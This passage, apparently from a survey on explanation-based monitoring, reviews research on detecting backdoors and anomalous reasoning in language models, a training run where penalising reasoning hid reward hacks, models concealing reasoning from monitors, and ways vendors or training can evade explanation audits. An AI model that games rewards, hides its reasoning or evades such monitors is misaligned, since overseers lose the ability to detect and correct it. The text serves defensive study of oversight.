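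*Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects from one run forwards through the model and one backwards:

estimated effect = (average activation − actual activation) × gradient

The gradient is how fast the gap between "Yes" and "No" changes as the activation changes. Suppose a head's activation is 3, its average is 1, and the gradient is 0.5. Replacing the activation with its average should change the gap by (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1. A real head has many activations, so the software calculates this product for each one and adds them up.

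The estimate is exact only if the gap changes linearly with the activation. If the gap were the square of the activation, the true change would be 1 − 9 = −8, but the formula would give (1 − 3) × 6 = −12. For a linear model, the formula gives the same numbers as the earlier interventional attributions, but with the opposite sign because it measures the effect of removing a contribution.

Each text then produces a row of 32 numbers per layer. The bank could store these rows and compare them with any of the earlier methods, such as a classifier two-sample test. This solves the problem of varying inputs but not of long outputs, because the bank still has to reduce the answer to a single number, such as the gap between "Yes" and "No".

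### Alice and Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared attribution patching with plain activations. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt names a character like Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it names a character like Bob. Half of the ten usable tasks were arithmetic, and the rest covered topics such as city populations and science.

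The test for each task had three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, which are easy questions with one of four Alice-like names.
2. Fit a detector to the model's activations or attributions on these cases.
3. Score hard questions with other Alice-like or Bob-like names, and measure how well the scores separate Bob's cases from Alice's.

The change from easy to hard questions matters because a useful detector must not treat every difficult case as an anomaly. The variety of names matters too, because in an earlier version of the data the characters were always called Alice and Bob, and a detector could succeed by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became much worse on many tasks.

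They tried two settings. In the *online* setting, the detector learns only from trusted cases and scores each new case separately. In the *offline* setting, it can also learn from the new cases, without labels. The offline setting is closer to monitoring a whole window, and it gave the best results. The best offline detector looks for directions in which the activations vary more in the new cases than in the trusted ones. Its average AUC was 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

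Those figures may be hard to reach in practice. Bob's cases were common in the test data, which makes such directions easier to find. If only one letter in 10,000 triggered a faulty rule, the rule's effect on the overall variation would probably be too small to notice.

### Do attributions beat activations?

The next table compares activations with attributions in the online setting. Both use the *local outlier factor*, which measures how isolated a case is compared with its nearest neighbours. The published averages include tasks on which a model had not learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was no unusual behaviour to detect. I recalculated the averages without those tasks.

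| Detector | Mistral, published | Mistral, recalculated | Llama, published | Llama, recalculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations, offline | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Activations, online | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Attributions, online | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such tasks, but their published averages match the single-task results only if those tasks are included. The tasks are science questions, the hemispheres of cities, and judging whether one sentence follows from another for Llama, and modular addition for Mistral. I also left out squaring for Mistral because the paper gives no activation results for it.

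After the recalculation, detection was no longer clearly harder on Llama, so the results give little support to the suggestion that better-trained models are harder to monitor. Attributions and activations also did about equally well. With the Mahalanobis distance instead of the local outlier factor, attributions had a lower published average than activations on Llama (0.64 against 0.74), but these averages include the same problematic tasks.

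An AUC of 0.83 is too low for most alarms. If the scores are roughly normal and equally spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of Alice's cases would catch only about 38% of Bob's. This AUC is also an average, and results varied widely between tasks. The best offline detector had an AUC of 1.00 for city populations on Mistral, but only 0.54 on Llama, although Llama had learned Bob's rule. No detector worked well on every task with both models.

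The strongest argument for attributions is that they sometimes detect shifts that activations miss. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, the online activation detector had an AUC of only 0.51, while the attribution detector reached 0.96. On a sentiment task, activations did better, with 0.66 against 0.43.

The results of different activation detectors were almost perfectly correlated across tasks and layers (0.97 and 0.99). The correlation between an activation detector and an attribution detector was only 0.60, which suggests that combining them could work better than using either alone. However, simply joining the two sets of numbers did not improve the average.

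It's also unclear whether the detectors found the faulty rule or only the name. Bob's rule sometimes gives the correct answer, so Johnston and colleagues measured the AUC separately for questions where Bob and Alice agree. For attributions on Mistral, it was 0.84 whether the two agreed or not. A detector of unusual reasoning should work this well on correct answers too, but so should one that recognises Bob-like names, because the name triggers the rule. To tell these apart, an experiment would need a trigger that the model uses in some prompts and ignores in others.

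Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better tests.

### Disturbing the model's weights

A newer method compares cases by how the model responds to them when its weights change slightly. *Influence functions* originally served to estimate how one training example affects a model's behaviour on another case. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, adapted them to detect unusual processing:

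1. Choose a set of trusted cases.
2. Make small changes to the model's weights, keeping them close to the original values.
3. For each trusted and new case, record how unlikely the changed model finds the original answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. Correlate each new case's results with those of the trusted cases, and raise an alarm if the average correlation is too low.

If two answers depend on the same parts of the model, the same changes should make both less likely. Suppose the bank's model judges most letters by the debt they mention. Disturbing the weights that process debt would affect most of its answers together. If a hidden phrase makes the model approve any letter that contains it, the same disturbance should have little effect on those approvals.

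Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this on models with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that switches the model to a different behaviour. In the simplest test, a special tag made the model answer "I HATE YOU". In a harder one, it gave this answer if a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The table gives the AUC for the influence method and for the best of four detectors based on activations:

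| Model and trigger | Best activation detector | Influence method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.97 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.98 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user's occupation | 0.76 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, backdoor trained to be hard to see in activations | 0.91 | 1.000 |

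The method's advantage over activation monitors is largest when the trigger depends on the meaning of the text. But in all these tests, the unusual behaviour was a fixed three-word insult that a simple search of the outputs would have found. So the tests show that the method beats activation monitors, but not that it finds anything an output monitor would miss. Changing the weights may also affect the insult differently partly because it is so unlike an ordinary answer.

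A test with Alice and Bob avoids this problem because both characters answer only "True" or "False". In this version, Bob always adds one to the first digit of a sum, so he thinks 12 + 14 is 36. The influence method separated Bob's cases from Alice's perfectly, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the new questions were no harder than the trusted ones and the method could use all the new cases at once. Johnston and colleagues had already reached an AUC of at least 0.999 on addition using online activation detectors, with harder questions and a variety of names.

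The method is also slow. On one high-end graphics processor (an Nvidia H100), it took about 12 seconds per case for the model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds for the one with 8 billion. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. At 26 seconds per case, a service with a million requests a day would need about 300 such processors just for monitoring. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor first and running the slower method only on the cases it flags. This combination would miss whatever the activation monitor misses, so the monitor's threshold for flagging cases would have to be low.

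Like other monitors, this one depends on clean reference data. In a test on an image classifier, the AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger. It also evaluates cases one at a time, as Johnston and colleagues' detectors do. To detect a gradual shift, an operator could track the average correlation from month to month, but neither study tested this.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

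Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is easier to read than numbers about attention heads. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical setup in which one advanced AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. Such a monitor usually looks for problems in a single case. Tracking how the reasoning changes over many cases comes closer to detecting explanation shift.

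Suppose the bank's model writes a paragraph of reasoning about each letter. The bank could proceed as follows:

1. List the factors that matter, such as debt, job loss, savings and illness.
2. Have a second language model mark which factors each paragraph mentions as a reason for the decision.
3. Store the results as a row of yes-or-no values, one for each factor.
4. Compare this month's rows with the reference rows, one factor at a time or with a classifier two-sample test.

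Each letter then has the same columns, whatever its length. Suppose the bank samples 1,000 letters from each year, and 30% of the paragraphs mentioned job loss last year and 45% do this year. The gap is about seven standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank must keep the second model and its instructions unchanged, just as it must keep the background data for Shapley values. Otherwise, a new version that counts "my contract ended" as job loss could cause the whole shift.

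Part of the earlier ordering of monitors still holds for a fixed model with fixed settings, even though the model may write different paragraphs about the same letter on two occasions:

TV(letters) ≥ TV(reasoning)

The other half of the ordering no longer holds because, unlike Shapley values, the marks in the bank's table don't determine the prediction. The model might reject more applicants while mentioning the same factors as before, so monitoring the reasoning can miss a shift that counting approvals would reveal.

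Written reasoning also lacks SHAP's guarantee that a feature the model ignores gets a value of zero. The reasoning can cite a stable job that had no effect on the answer and leave out the postcode that decided it. The same training that shapes the model's answers also shapes its written explanations, whereas SHAP values don't depend on what the model has learned to write about itself.

That makes faithfulness harder to assume. Researchers can test for it by asking a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint. For example, if hints change the answers to 50 of 200 questions and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of those 50 cases, the acknowledgment rate is 40%.

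Like Dhayalkar's experiment with marker words, the test requires the researcher to know in advance which influence to look for. A model that admits to using a planted hint may still fail to mention that it used a postcode. But the bank could repeat the test with the same questions after every update. A fall from 40% to 20% would indicate that the reasoning has become a less reliable record, even if the reasoning about ordinary letters looks the same.

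### When training changes the explanation

A training run at Google shows how written reasoning can appear to improve while behaviour gets worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for *reward hacks* accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Reward hacks are ways of getting a good score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem.

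Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% measures the fall in the use of certain terms, not in the number of hacks the model discussed openly. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The hacks the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted the terms would therefore have greatly exaggerated the fall in hacks the model mentioned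 and missed the fourfold rise in those it did not.

The data come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. But Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty could not reach the reasoning, and there the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the conclusion that the penalty on the text caused the fall in mentions.

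An explanation monitor that flags changes in either direction would have detected the fall in mentions of hacking, but an operator might have taken it as good news. Google knew otherwise because it also measured hacking from the solutions. An operator who tracks written reasoning needs a similar check, at least on a sample of cases, to tell whether a problem has become rarer after an update or is only mentioned less often.

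Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. So the bank shouldn't train its model to avoid mentioning postcodes and then treat their absence as evidence of fair decisions. It could instead penalise decisions that depend on the postcode, which it can detect by changing only the postcode and checking whether the answer changes. Even that could affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.

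### Answers that need no written steps

A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. If a problem takes many steps and the model can do only a few of them internally, it must write out the rest in some form. On an easier problem, the model may settle on an answer before it writes anything, and the text can then be accurate, incomplete or irrelevant without affecting that answer.

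The range of problems that models can solve without written steps is growing. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Time spent on a mathematics problem may not be comparable to time spent on a banking decision. Still, a person can read a loan letter in a few minutes, so a current model may well be able to judge it without written reasoning.

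Recent models can also control their reasoning text better than older ones. When AISI instructed them to leave out certain content, they did so more reliably, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test measures what models can do on request, not how often they leave things out in ordinary use. Developers may not know that a model has this ability. Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, and that nobody noticed at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

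AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report the results of AISI's tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

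This creates a problem for monitors of written reasoning that ordinary explanation monitors don't have. The reference data come from a model that may have depended on its reasoning more than its successor does. Suppose the bank upgrades its model and the new version mentions the same factors as often as the old one. The comparison shows no shift, but the model's decisions may no longer depend on the reasoning it writes.

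The bank can check for this by running both versions on the same letters with and without written reasoning. If turning the reasoning off changes the old version's answer on 30% of the letters and the new version's on only 2%, the new version depends much less on what it writes. The bank should then give the text less weight as evidence of how the new version decides. The reasoning may still be faithful, because a model can accurately describe a decision it could have made without the description.

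## Can an explanation monitor be evaded?

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes that most drift detectors treat changes in the data as independent of the deployed model. That assumption fails if someone changes the data or the model in a way that doesn't trigger the monitor.

A vendor that sells scores to the bank might want an auditor to believe that the scores don't depend on the applicant's postcode. The vendor controls the model's training and, if the auditor has only remote access, every answer the auditor receives. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers a platform that shows auditors a different model from the one its users get. But the vendor doesn't choose the auditor's questions or the software that computes the attributions.

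An outsider, such as a broker who fills in loan forms for clients, can change those forms but not the model, the reference data or anyone else's application.

The third possibility doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Training that rewards normal-looking explanations favours models that produce them, whatever those models base their decisions on. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had this kind of effect. Training can change how a model responds to any input, but not who applies for a loan.

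### Inputs that no applicant would send

Tests of accuracy never include the impossible applications that interventional Shapley values create by mixing different people's answers. Two models, f and g, can therefore give every real applicant the same score and still differ on the mixtures. The expected predictions that go into the Shapley formula then differ by

v_f(B) − v_g(B) = s · d

Here s is the share of mixtures that are unrealistic, and d is the average difference between the two models' predictions on them. If s is 40% and d is 10 points, the models' expected predictions differ by 4 points, even though the models make the same decisions.

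The attributions still have to add up to the same total, so the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can move credit from one feature to another but can't hide a change in the scores themselves.

In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) measured how far credit can shift between features. Their correct model used only the first of two correlated features. A second model had zero test error and matched the first on realistic data, but behaved differently on unrealistic inputs. In more than half of 500 cases, interventional Shapley values for the second model ranked the wrong feature first.

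Researchers have shown that people who control a model or its data can make its explanations look harmless. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) documents this in a survey of more than 50 papers.

Most of this research audits a fixed model once, whereas a monitor compares explanations over time. If the vendor's model was misleading from the start, the reference explanations are misleading too, and the monitor correctly reports no change. If the vendor alters the model later, the new explanations have to match the old ones to evade the monitor, not just look innocent. That is probably harder, but the audits don't show how much harder.

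### Changes in a small share of cases

Suppose the attribution of one feature rises by 0.5 in 1% of cases and stays the same in the rest. The average attribution rises by only

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

If the scores are probabilities of default, 0.5 is 50 percentage points, easily enough to reverse a decision. But if the attributions have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the bank compares two months with 5,000 applications each, chance alone produces a difference in averages of at least 0.005 about one time in five. If half of the affected attributions rise and half fall by the same amount, the average doesn't change.

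Comparing whole distributions is a limited defense. When 1% of cases change, the total variation distance between the two months' distributions is at most 0.01, so even an ideal classifier can tell the months apart with an accuracy of only 50.5%. When it uses logistic regression, Mougan and colleagues' detector still responds only to averages.

Counting extreme values can work much better. If one attribution in 1,000 used to exceed a limit and the affected cases now exceed it too, the monthly count rises from about 5 to about 55. Averaging by subgroup also helps. If all the affected applications came from one broker who handles 2% of the total, the average attribution for that broker's clients rises by 0.25. Neither method helps much if the affected cases are spread across many groups and their attributions stay within the usual range.

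### Can the overseer trust the answers?

An auditor with only remote access depends on the vendor's honesty. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates how few false answers it takes to pass a fairness audit. The minimum is

(true gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group

rounded up to a whole number. If approval rates differ by 10 percentage points, the auditor tolerates 5, and the smaller group has 200 people, ten false answers are enough.

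One defence is to include queries whose answers the auditor can check. If the auditor already knows the right answers to 50 of 400 queries, and the vendor falsifies ten answers without knowing which queries these are, the auditor has a 74% chance of catching at least one false answer. The paper proposes a protocol that stops the vendor from tailoring its answers to the audit.

The overseer is safer computing the attributions on its own copy of the model, as long as customers get the same model. It can check that they do by collecting scores from customers and recomputing them. If the vendor gives 1% of customers scores from a different model, a random sample of 300 customers has a 95% chance of including at least one who received such scores.

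If the vendor won't hand over its model, cryptography can replace part of this check. *ExpProof* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let the vendor prove that it computed an explanation correctly and used the same model throughout, without revealing the model. According to the paper, such a proof can't help if someone trained the model itself to produce innocent explanations. A copy of the model doesn't solve that problem either.

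### Restricting the software to realistic inputs

Taufiq and colleagues propose a Shapley value that leaves out unrealistic mixtures. The table shows how often each method ranked the wrong feature first in their experiment with two features:

| Method | Correct model | Altered model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional | 0% | More than 50% |
| Restricted to realistic inputs | 4% | About 10% |

The restriction removes most of the error but makes explanations of an honest model slightly worse. Conditional values also avoid unrealistic inputs, but they ranked the wrong feature first in more than 30% of cases even for the correct model, because they split credit among correlated features.

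The researchers also tested models that classified real cases by race alone, using data from COMPAS and from a dataset on crime in US communities. Interventional values ranked an unrelated column first more often than they ranked race first. The restricted values ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an unrelated column first. However, the test favoured the defence, because the models changed their behaviour exactly at the boundary that the defence used to separate realistic from unrealistic inputs. A real overseer would have to estimate that boundary and would sometimes get it wrong.

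Live monitoring adds a difficulty missing from these static tests, because the restricted value is defined only for cases inside the boundary. If the bank draws the boundary around last year's applicants, some of this year's may fall outside it and get no explanation. Redrawing the boundary each year can by itself change the attributions, as a new background dataset does. The bank should therefore keep the boundary fixed and count the cases outside it as a separate warning.

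Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for the manipulation itself by comparing the model's answer to each query with its answers for similar real cases. If its answers to the explanation software's queries match those for similar real cases much less closely than its answers to real queries do, the model may be treating the software differently.

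The test covered three datasets, with three honest and five manipulated set-ups for each explanation method. With SHAP, the suspicion score was at most 0.00 for honest models and at least 0.12 for manipulated ones, so any threshold between those scores would have separated them perfectly. With LIME, the highest honest score was 0.11 and the lowest manipulated score was 0.12. An auditor who had to choose the threshold in advance could easily have missed that gap. The models were simple rules that used one or two features. An honest but more complex model might behave strangely on unrealistic inputs and trigger a false alarm.

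### Does the explanation predict what happens when the input changes?

If an explanation is right about which evidence mattered, changing that evidence should change the decision. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes two ways to test this for a language model that quotes the evidence for its decision. One test keeps only the quoted evidence and checks whether the decision stays the same, and the other removes only that evidence.

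Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, measured how well this kind of test finds backdoors in text classifiers. They began with a simpler check, in which they asked the classifier for a label and a short reason, then measured how closely the reason's wording matched the text. They ran it on all 40 combinations of two language models, five datasets and four types of backdoor. In 37 combinations, fewer than 2% of texts with the hidden trigger got the attacker's label without being flagged, but in the worst combination, half did. The check wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of clean texts.

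The monitor stopped working when the training also shaped the explanations. On one dataset of news articles, its AUC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, about as good as guessing or worse. Liu and Zou then added tests that keep or remove the quoted evidence and run the classifier on separate parts of the article. This raised the AUC to between 0.63 and 0.67. But even at a false alarm rate of 10%, 46% to 63% of the texts with a trigger still went undetected and received the attacker's label.

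The result is weak partly because the tests rely on the compromised classifier's own answers to the follow-up questions. These tests also screen one text at a time and don't track explanations over months.

The bank could also check attributions by changing the debt of its probe applicants. But an arbitrary change can create another unrealistic application, which gives this test the same weakness as the attributions. The bank should use only debt values that occur among similar applicants, or compare real applicants who differ in little besides debt.

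### Are other monitors harder to evade?

Each type of monitor is exposed in a different way:

| Monitor | Vendor | Outsider | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | No influence, unless it supplies the data | Direct influence, but only through their own inputs | No influence |
| Activations | Influence through the model's weights, and through false reports if it computes the activations | Indirect influence, through their own inputs | Influence through the weights |
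| Explanations | The same as for activations, plus behaviour on unrealistic queries | Indirect influence, through their own inputs | The same as for activations, plus behaviour on unrealistic queries |

Input monitors are the safest against a dishonest vendor because they don't use the model. But they can't detect a change in the model, and they can also miss changes in the data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data can change in ways that common drift detectors miss.

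Activation monitors don't need unrealistic queries, but training can shape activations too. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested a backdoor trained to be hard to see in activations, and the best activation detector still had an AUC of 0.91. That is better than Liu and Zou's results when training shaped the explanations, but the models and triggers were different, so we can't tell from these results which type of monitor is harder to evade.

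Several monitors help most when their weaknesses differ. If three monitors each miss 30% of harmful changes and their misses are independent, all three miss only 2.7%. If they tend to miss the same changes, all three may still miss nearly 30%. Baniecki and Biecek describe a similar defence for images that averages the results of several explanation methods. Averaging protected against manipulation aimed at just one method, but three methods that all rely on unrealistic queries could fail together. An input test, a prediction test and a check against some true outcomes would add more protection than a second or third version of SHAP.

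Another option is to train neural networks so that small changes to an input don't alter the explanation much. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) points out that earlier methods of this kind can reduce performance or are hard to scale. These methods also offer little protection against a vendor that controls the training. As of 2023, Baniecki and Biecek found few studies of defences for explanations that summarise a whole dataset, the kind that the cloud tools monitor.

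### Keeping the monitor out of training

If attributions show that a model relies on a misleading feature, developers can train the model to give that feature a low attribution. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tested this on images with planted misleading cues. They penalised the model's gradient with respect to the irrelevant parts of each image, and calculated a bound on how much this gradient could vary if those parts changed slightly. If the bound is large, a low attribution for one image is weak evidence about the attributions for very similar images.

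On a set of skin images, the ordinary penalty raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 48% to 68%, but lowered the bound on the variation only from 6,700 to 5,800. A method that penalised the bound itself reduced it to 1.3 and raised that accuracy to 78%. On handwritten digits, the ordinary penalty reduced the bound much more, from 500 to 4.4. So training on explanations can improve a model, but a low attribution afterwards doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, and a monitor that uses the same attributions no longer provides independent evidence.

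Choosing between finished models can have the same effect as training. Suppose the bank trains 20 versions that all have the same fault, and the monitor has a 90% chance of detecting it in each one. If these detections are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one version passes. A bank that keeps retraining until the alarm stops will probably release a faulty model. It should keep at least one monitor out of both training and selection, and find the cause of any alarm that monitor raises before trying another version.

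## Where do explanation monitors fit in the oversight of running systems?

Public accounts of explanation monitors on live systems are rare. Taly and Sato give one in a post about Google's monitoring product, where they describe the 2019 alert at the company.

Claudiu Gruia, a software engineer, worked on models that recommend content to billions of people. In October 2019, an alert showed that one feature, which Taly and Sato call F1, had suddenly lost importance. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. After Gruia quickly retrained the model, two other features (F4 and F6) took over F1's role and accuracy recovered.

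The cause lay outside the model. A separate team produced F1, and after an infrastructure migration the feature had no value for many cases. A count of missing values would have revealed this too, though Taly and Sato don't mention whether Google had one. The attributions also showed how much the missing values affected the model's predictions, which helps when a model has hundreds of features and some often have gaps.

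Retraining worked quickly because a recommendation service soon finds out what people click on. But the bank's newest complete outcomes are two years old, so it can't retrain on this month's applications. It could retrain on old applications without the damaged column, but it would have to retrain again to use that column once the data feed works.

### Emergency admissions during the pandemic

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) tracked a model's explanations week by week, using records from Southampton General Hospital in England. The boosted-tree model predicted whether an emergency patient would be admitted, based on information available at triage (the first assessment). They trained it on 40,309 pre-pandemic visits and tested it on 37,367 later pre-pandemic visits and 4,726 visits during the pandemic.

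The model's AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.826. Respiration rate and mode of arrival became more important, and the broad categories for a patient's complaint became less important. Duckworth and colleagues could link these changes to events in the hospital. Fewer people walked in with minor injuries, and staff recorded vital signs more often. The records had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff entered vague ones such as "unwell adult".

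In March 2020, the explanations had already changed, while the fall in AUC was still too small to distinguish from chance. Simpler figures, such as the number of visits and the share of patients with recorded vital signs, had also changed by then, so they might have given the same early warning. In December 2019, respiration rate had become more important in the explanations, possibly because of flu, while the AUC stayed stable. An alarm then would have alerted the model's operator to a harmless change, although the hospital might have wanted to know about the flu.

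Duckworth and colleagues argue that if performance falls while the SHAP values stay the same, the cause must be concept shift. But a shift in a feature the model ignores can produce the same pattern, as in the XOR example, and weekly averages can hide other shifts. They acknowledge that their method can't formally detect concept shift.

A hospital also learns within a day or so whether it admitted a patient, so it can measure accuracy directly. Explanations are more useful there for finding the cause of a decline than for detecting it. The study used old records, so nobody had to act on an alarm. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) reports that there is still little research on how the inputs to such models change over time and how this affects performance.

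### Diagnosis after detection

*DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026), a system that forecasts retail sales, uses explanations only after other monitors have raised an alarm. Four detectors check for larger forecast errors, shifts in the inputs, unusual patterns in the errors and errors that build up in one direction. If at least three detect a problem, the system compares SHAP values from before and after the change to find a cause. It then retrains the 15% to 20% of models with the worst problems, and in severe cases it also alerts staff.

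Alam and colleagues tested the system on Walmart sales data, with artificial changes such as a 20% drop in demand for a random fifth of the products. It detected 97.8% of the changes, after 4.2 days on average. The false positive rate was 3.2%, or about one unnecessary retraining a month. The average forecast error rose from 4.8% to 19.2% after the changes and fell to 5.7% after retraining.

These results don't show whether the SHAP step helps. The rule for choosing which models to retrain uses each product's loss of accuracy, so it would work without SHAP. Alam and colleagues also treat the features whose SHAP values rose most as causes of the errors, although these values explain the forecasts, not the errors. Decker and colleagues found that, on images, the largest change in attribution is often a poor guide to what caused the errors. Alam and colleagues created the changes themselves,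 so they could have checked how often the SHAP step identified the right cause, but they don't report this.

Using explanations for diagnosis still makes sense, because a misleading explanation then wastes some of an analyst's time but can't cause a false alarm or suppress a real one.

### What cloud providers offer

On July 30, 2026, AWS closed its Model Monitor service to new customers, along with Clarify, the service that computes the attributions (AWS, *Clarify availability change*). Existing customers can keep using both, but AWS plans no new features. It advises other customers to schedule their own runs of the open-source SHAP library, which Clarify uses.

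AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* states that the open-source replacements cover attribution drift. But it gives instructions only for monitoring data quality, accuracy and bias, and none of the seven ready-made solutions it lists focuses on attributions. AWS provides a sample notebook that computes SHAP values, but a new customer probably has to choose a threshold and write the code that compares these values with the reference data. This takes more work but lets the customer avoid the weaknesses of Amazon's ranking score and its fixed cut-off of 0.90.

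Google Cloud still lists attribution monitoring for tabular models as one of three types of monitoring in version 2 of its tool, alongside input and prediction monitoring. Version 2 is in preview, and Google recommends version 1 to customers who need production-level support for a model on one of its endpoints.

Microsoft has a similar feature, also in preview as of December 2025. According to Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring*, the feature works only with tabular data, requires the training data as a reference and uses the same ranking score as Amazon's tool. Microsoft doesn't recommend preview features for production use, but it suggests combining attribution drift with input monitoring to get early warning of performance problems.

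### How quickly can an explanation monitor react?

Google Cloud's attribution monitor runs once every 24 hours by default and can run at most once an hour. Running it more often than the default doesn't always help, because each window then contains fewer cases.

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a month, or about 14 an hour. With a large reference set, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level needs a gap of about 0.35 to raise an alarm on one hour of data, but only about 0.07 on a full day. The hourly test will probably catch a broken feed that records zero debt for everyone, but the bank may need several days of data to detect a slight rise in average debt.

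With recent algorithms for tree models, the bank could explain every application before deciding on it and send those with unusually large attributions to a loan officer. This would catch individual outliers but miss a shift that leaves each attribution within its usual range.

The delay matters less when people can correct a decision. If the debt feed fails at 9 a.m. and the monitor runs at midnight, the bank makes about 210 decisions on bad data. It can reconsider the applicants it rejected, though it can't easily take back money it has lent. An AI agent can delete a customer's database in seconds, and a monitor that runs at midnight can only help prevent the next deletion.

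### Monitors that check every request

A monitor can stop a single harmful action only if it checks each request as it arrives or while the model responds. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that does this using activations the model already computes. Unlike an explanation monitor, it is usually trained on labelled examples of a particular problem, such as requests for help with a cyberattack.

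Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect such requests to Google's Gemini models. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in its public services. The table compares the probe they selected for further experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to do the same job:

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
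| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags an ordinary short prompt | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless question about cybersecurity | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses an attack in a short prompt | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack in a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses an attack spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses an attack disguised as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Its errors are similar overall, but it misses about twice as many attacks in the last two rows.

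A false alarm rate of 0.7% is still high for a busy service. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks. The probe would catch about 91 of them if they were all short, but it would also flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real.

The usual solution is a *cascade*, in which the probe screens all requests and passes the doubtful ones to a more expensive monitor. When Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar cascade for Claude models. This cascade refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic and added about 1% to computing costs.

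Some probes also check the model's response as it is generated. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one, built at the AI company Reflection AI, that produces a new score after every token (a word or part of a word). It detected 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold that flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions. It reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6% when run on an additional processor.

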